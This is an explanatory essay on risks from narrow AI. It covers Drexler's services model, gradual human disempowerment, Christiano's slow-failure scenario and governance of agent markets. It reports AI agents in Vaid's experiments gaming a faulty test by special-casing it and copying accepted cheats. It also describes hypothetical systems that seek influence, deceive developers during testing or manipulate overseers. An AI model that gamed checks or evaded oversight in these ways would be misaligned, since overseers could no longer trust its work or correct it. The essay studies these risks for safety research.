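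Finally, someone who steals a narrow system, such as the scan reader, gains only that system's abilities. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that some risks, such as losing control of AI, depend on AGI, but points out that an expert who wants to develop a biological weapon needs only a model that is very good at biology. Dividing skills among systems helps most when an attack requires several skills, because the attacker then needs several suppliers, any of whom may refuse. But the division can also hide the attack, because each supplier sees only part of it.

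### Drexler's list of remaining risks

Drexler himself thinks AI services bring "ample risks". Criminals and hostile governments could use these services, although others could use similar ones for detection and defence.

Services can also cause unintended harm. Drexler writes that "one person's service may be another person's threat", whether to privacy, jobs, businesses or military security. A program that predicts what a shop's customers will buy next helps the shop, but may reveal things the customers wanted to keep private. Both sides can have legitimate interests, so engineers can't resolve the conflict by making the program more accurate.

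Some harmful services are popular with the people they harm. Drexler's examples are AI systems that make games more addictive or choose messages for their appeal, whether or not they are true. A program that picks the next video for a teenager to watch doesn't need general intelligence, and it may be doing what its makers trained it to do.

People could also use the services to build the kind of AGI agent that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. Drexler finds it somewhat reassuring that such an agent would arrive in a world that already had advanced services for security, monitoring other AI systems, and predicting what people would object to. He accepts that these services would reduce the danger but not remove it, and that no sharp line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

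His last item is that connected services might together start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He thinks researchers need to study this both by working out how to build stable systems and by looking at how agents behave.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control of their institutions even if every machine followed its instructions. Kulveit et al. (2025) argue in "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment" that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

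Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and votes. People can withhold what an institution needs, so they have some influence over it. Each time a machine takes over one of these functions, the institution depends on people a little less. Managers buy the machines only to save money, and competitors then have to buy them too. Losses of influence reinforce each other, because people with less economic power have less say over politics and culture, and changes in politics and culture can make it easier to hand over more work to machines. The loss of influence may eventually become practically irreversible.

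*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, though they could still be numerous and well off.

In a made-up example, a state gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a third of all workers go on strike, it loses 20 per cent of its revenue, so the government has a strong reason to negotiate. Narrow machines then take over farms, factories and offices one at a time, until wage taxes provide only 5 per cent of revenue and the companies that own the machines provide most of the rest. The same strike now costs the state less than 2 per cent of its revenue, and the government has much more reason to negotiate with a few owners who threaten to move their machines abroad than with millions of workers.

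The state also has less financial reason to invest in its citizens. If a year of schooling raises someone's wages by £2,000 and the state takes 30 per cent, it gets back £600 a year. Once there are almost no wages to raise, the state still pays for the school but gets little back in tax. Citizens can still vote for schools, but a vote has an effect only if officials act on the result. A government that wanted to ignore an election has usually needed police and soldiers to obey it, and machines that do part of their work weaken that check too.

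The state in this scenario needs only narrow systems, such as harvesters, factory robots, a program that assesses company taxes, and perhaps some patrol drones. The danger grows as these systems take over more tasks. While people still do the tasks that machines can't, they can withhold their labor, but they would lose that leverage if narrow systems covered everything.

The change may begin before machines replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams are faster, businesses may prefer them even when their work reflects human values less well than work done by people alone.

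### Would people really lose their influence?

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people can lose their wages without losing their power, because the machines' owners still collect income from them and the state can tax that income and share it out. He finds it fairly plausible that a few owners and officials would end up with most of the power, but much less plausible that everyone would lose it. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI systems do as people intend is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects people to understand the process better as it happens and to have time to respond, because it is gradual.

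Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that owners keep their property only while the state enforces their rights, so people who live on investments or state payments depend heavily on a state that no longer needs them. He also thinks control can become nominal. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the King's name, but the King now has little say in how it is spent. Another reader objected that the kings' loss of power looked more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded.

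Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about who would control culture. Davidson expects people with money to keep control, since they choose what to watch and read. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can change what buyers demand.

If all the machines are narrow, Davidson's version seems more likely than Kulveit's. The machines wouldn't earn wages or own shares, so the income would still go to people, though perhaps very few of them. But Davidson is optimistic partly because he expects leaders to have truthful, superintelligent assistants that could warn them that their choices were leading to disaster, and no collection of narrow systems can do that.

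In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one reader argued that corrigible AI, which is roughly AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve the problem. The tax program is already corrigible in this ordinary sense, because the ministry can turn it off at any time. The reader had a more demanding property in mind, but even perfectly obedient machines obey particular people, in this example the ministry and the owners.

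In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kulveit and others on sociological grounds. In those scenarios, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, whereas real people organise and fight back. In the invented state, workers could demand shares in the machines while wages still provided 40 per cent of revenue, long before a strike became useless. Jedlička borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The objection makes a smooth decline less plausible, but Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could still set off severe social conflict.

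### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow loss of control in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He starts from the premise that machine learning works best for goals that people can measure easily and quickly. A police force can count reported crimes, for instance, but people want less actual crime.

Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 80 per cent of them. A narrow program has to find the best way to reduce the number of reports from 800. More patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and cut the reports to 720. A longer and more annoying online reporting form would prevent none, but if only 60 per cent of victims completed it, the reports would fall to 600, so the program would recommend the form.

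People would probably catch this mistake and choose a better measure. Christiano expects that to work for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, he thinks people will need machine learning to find and fix the problems, and it will need an easy measure too. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

Ngo replied in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* that very powerful narrow AI should also make people better at steering the future. In the burglary example, another narrow program could estimate how many victims never report the crime. Christiano agreed that people could benefit enormously, but he worried about their relative influence. People currently do nearly all the steering, and he expects other kinds of reasoning to take over a growing share. He also accepted that reasoning that isn't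 "agentic" is no cause for concern, provided that "agentic" covers everything that steers the future. By that standard, a scan reader is harmless, but a set of programs that distributes police patrols, loans and school places might not be.

### Failures between systems

Programs that each do their own job correctly can fail together. Suppose a hospital's dosing program correctly stops a patient's blood thinner two days before an operation. An emergency then takes up the operating theatre, so the scheduling program correctly moves the operation to the next day. If emergencies delay the operation five days in a row, the patient spends a week without protection against blood clots, even though tests of either program alone would find nothing wrong.

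Pricing software provides a real example. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research showing that pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Imagine two petrol stations that each earn £1,000 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns £1,500 that day, but its rival matches the cut and both then earn £600 a day. Over ten days, the station that cuts its price earns

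£1,500 + 9 × £600 = £6,900

instead of £10,000. Once each program has learned that the other matches every cut, both leave their prices high. Neither contains an instruction to collude, and customers pay too much anyway. This is better evidence about narrow AI than any experiment with chatbots, because a pricing program may do nothing except set prices.

Responsibility is also hard to assign in such cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands" and doubt that central oversight of a very large group of agents will always be possible.

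Christiano's essay also describes how failures could spread. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack pushes a few automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Their mistakes change the conditions for other systems, which then fail too, and frightened people make mistakes of their own. If society has become too dependent on these systems, it may not recover.

In Christiano's worst case, some of the systems also seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence will do good work as long as that work brings it influence. During a crisis, good work may no longer be the best way to gain it. He thinks this could happen in an economy of many interacting agents as well as in a single network. But he is describing systems with a detailed understanding of the world, which a dosing program doesn't have. Narrow systems probably wouldn't have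 hidden goals, but their failures could still spread.

### How cheating spread among AI agents

General models can pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based mostly on OpenAI models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests it could see required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code that treated the test as a special case. An agent that couldn't do the task as described was supposed to stop and explain why. Agents cheated if they made their code produce the wrong answer to pass the test.

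Only 7 per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Code that had passed the visible tests carried the label "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the agents saw. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

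| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44 per cent in the first column looks high compared with the 7 per cent for agents that worked alone. Another experiment showed that much of the difference came from one sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence and no teammates' work to read, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence.

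Claude Opus 5.5 is also a general model, but it never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test would accept, it reported the faulty test instead.

Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission, or that the cheat may show other agents a method that works. Both probably contribute, because agents copied a cheat much less often when its label said "rejected", but many still copied it. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The reviewer caught nearly all the cheats even though it was the same model as the agents it reviewed.

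Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. One round later, 11 per cent of the agents were cheating, and four rounds later, 30 per cent were. The rate was 44 per cent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent for the others. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more than twice as likely as others to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation.

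Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the percentages don't predict how often working teams of agents will cheat. They also don't apply directly to narrow systems. A coding specialist made from a general model might learn to cheat from another program's work, but a scan reader can't, because it never reads such work.

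### Rules for groups of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose to manage groups of agents somewhat as governments manage markets. The agents would trade with each other in a controlled environment, separated by gates from the internet, real money and essential services. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record would let investigators trace harm to the decision that caused it. Agents with a bad reputation would lose access to important work. If activity became dangerously fast or strange, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the market.

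An agent might also have to deposit a bond before taking on a risky task, and lose the bond if caught cheating. Suppose the agent's owner gains £10 each time it cheats, and an overseer catches it one time in five. With a £50 bond, the expected loss from cheating is 0.2 × £50 = £10, so any larger bond makes cheating unprofitable.

These rules are only one layer of the plan. Each agent would have to pass safety tests before it joined, trained people with the power to intervene would watch the market, and the law would make owners liable for damage. Tomašev and colleagues expect every layer to fail sometimes, and hope that the layers won't all fail for the same reason. They also note that careful agents cost more to run and take longer, so careless ones could undercut them unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate.

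They suggest that such a group might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch messages and payments between agents more easily than they can interpret the reasoning inside one network. That may be true of a small market, but they concede that a large one could have far too many transactions for people to check, and a very capable system might manipulate the people checking them.

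There is hardly any direct evidence that the plan would work. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to build and test small versions first. Ruan's *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes an elaborate scheme along similar lines, but illustrates it only with a case study of the design, and the foundation behind it has its own crypto token.

Vaid's experiments come closest to testing parts of such a plan, and the results are mixed. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. When agents saw one cheater and no "accepted" label, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings to 2. But once the cheat was labelled "accepted" in the record, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

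This is a problem for one of the proposed market rules, under which software would automatically pay an agent whose work passed a check. If the check had a flaw, every other agent could infer from the payment that cheating was acceptable. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not try it. None of the 17 experiments tested bonds or reputations.

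### Which alignment problems would go away?

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some alignment problems would disappear if every system, and every connected group of systems, were narrow. No system would have enough knowledge of the world to plan across many fields to gain power or avoid being switched off. Developers would not have to fit everything people care about into the goals of one powerful agent, which Drexler considers a needlessly hard approach to alignment. A system that reads scans would not behave well in tests to deceive its developers, because it would have no concept of them.

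The safety argument holds only if "narrow" is taken strictly. A specialist system that developers fine-tune from a general model may not qualify, since it can still misbehave outside its specialty. If a network of limited agents grew into a patchwork AGI, the network could again have the problems that its individual agents lacked.

Other problems would be smaller. A narrow system can still exploit a badly chosen score, as the burglary program did, but in fewer ways. That program could recommend a longer form, whereas a general agent with the same score might also pressure victims or alter the police database. Testing would be easier too, because a system that accepts only chest scans can fail in fewer unexpected ways than one that accepts any request.

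Making AI systems narrow does little to reduce the risks from badly chosen goals, single skills that are dangerous by themselves, services that please people while harming them, or failures that arise between systems. It could even speed up gradual disempowerment. A ministry might hesitate to trust a general agent with its work but have fewer doubts about 20 well-tested programs that did the same work. It would then need its taxpayers as little as if it had used the general agent.
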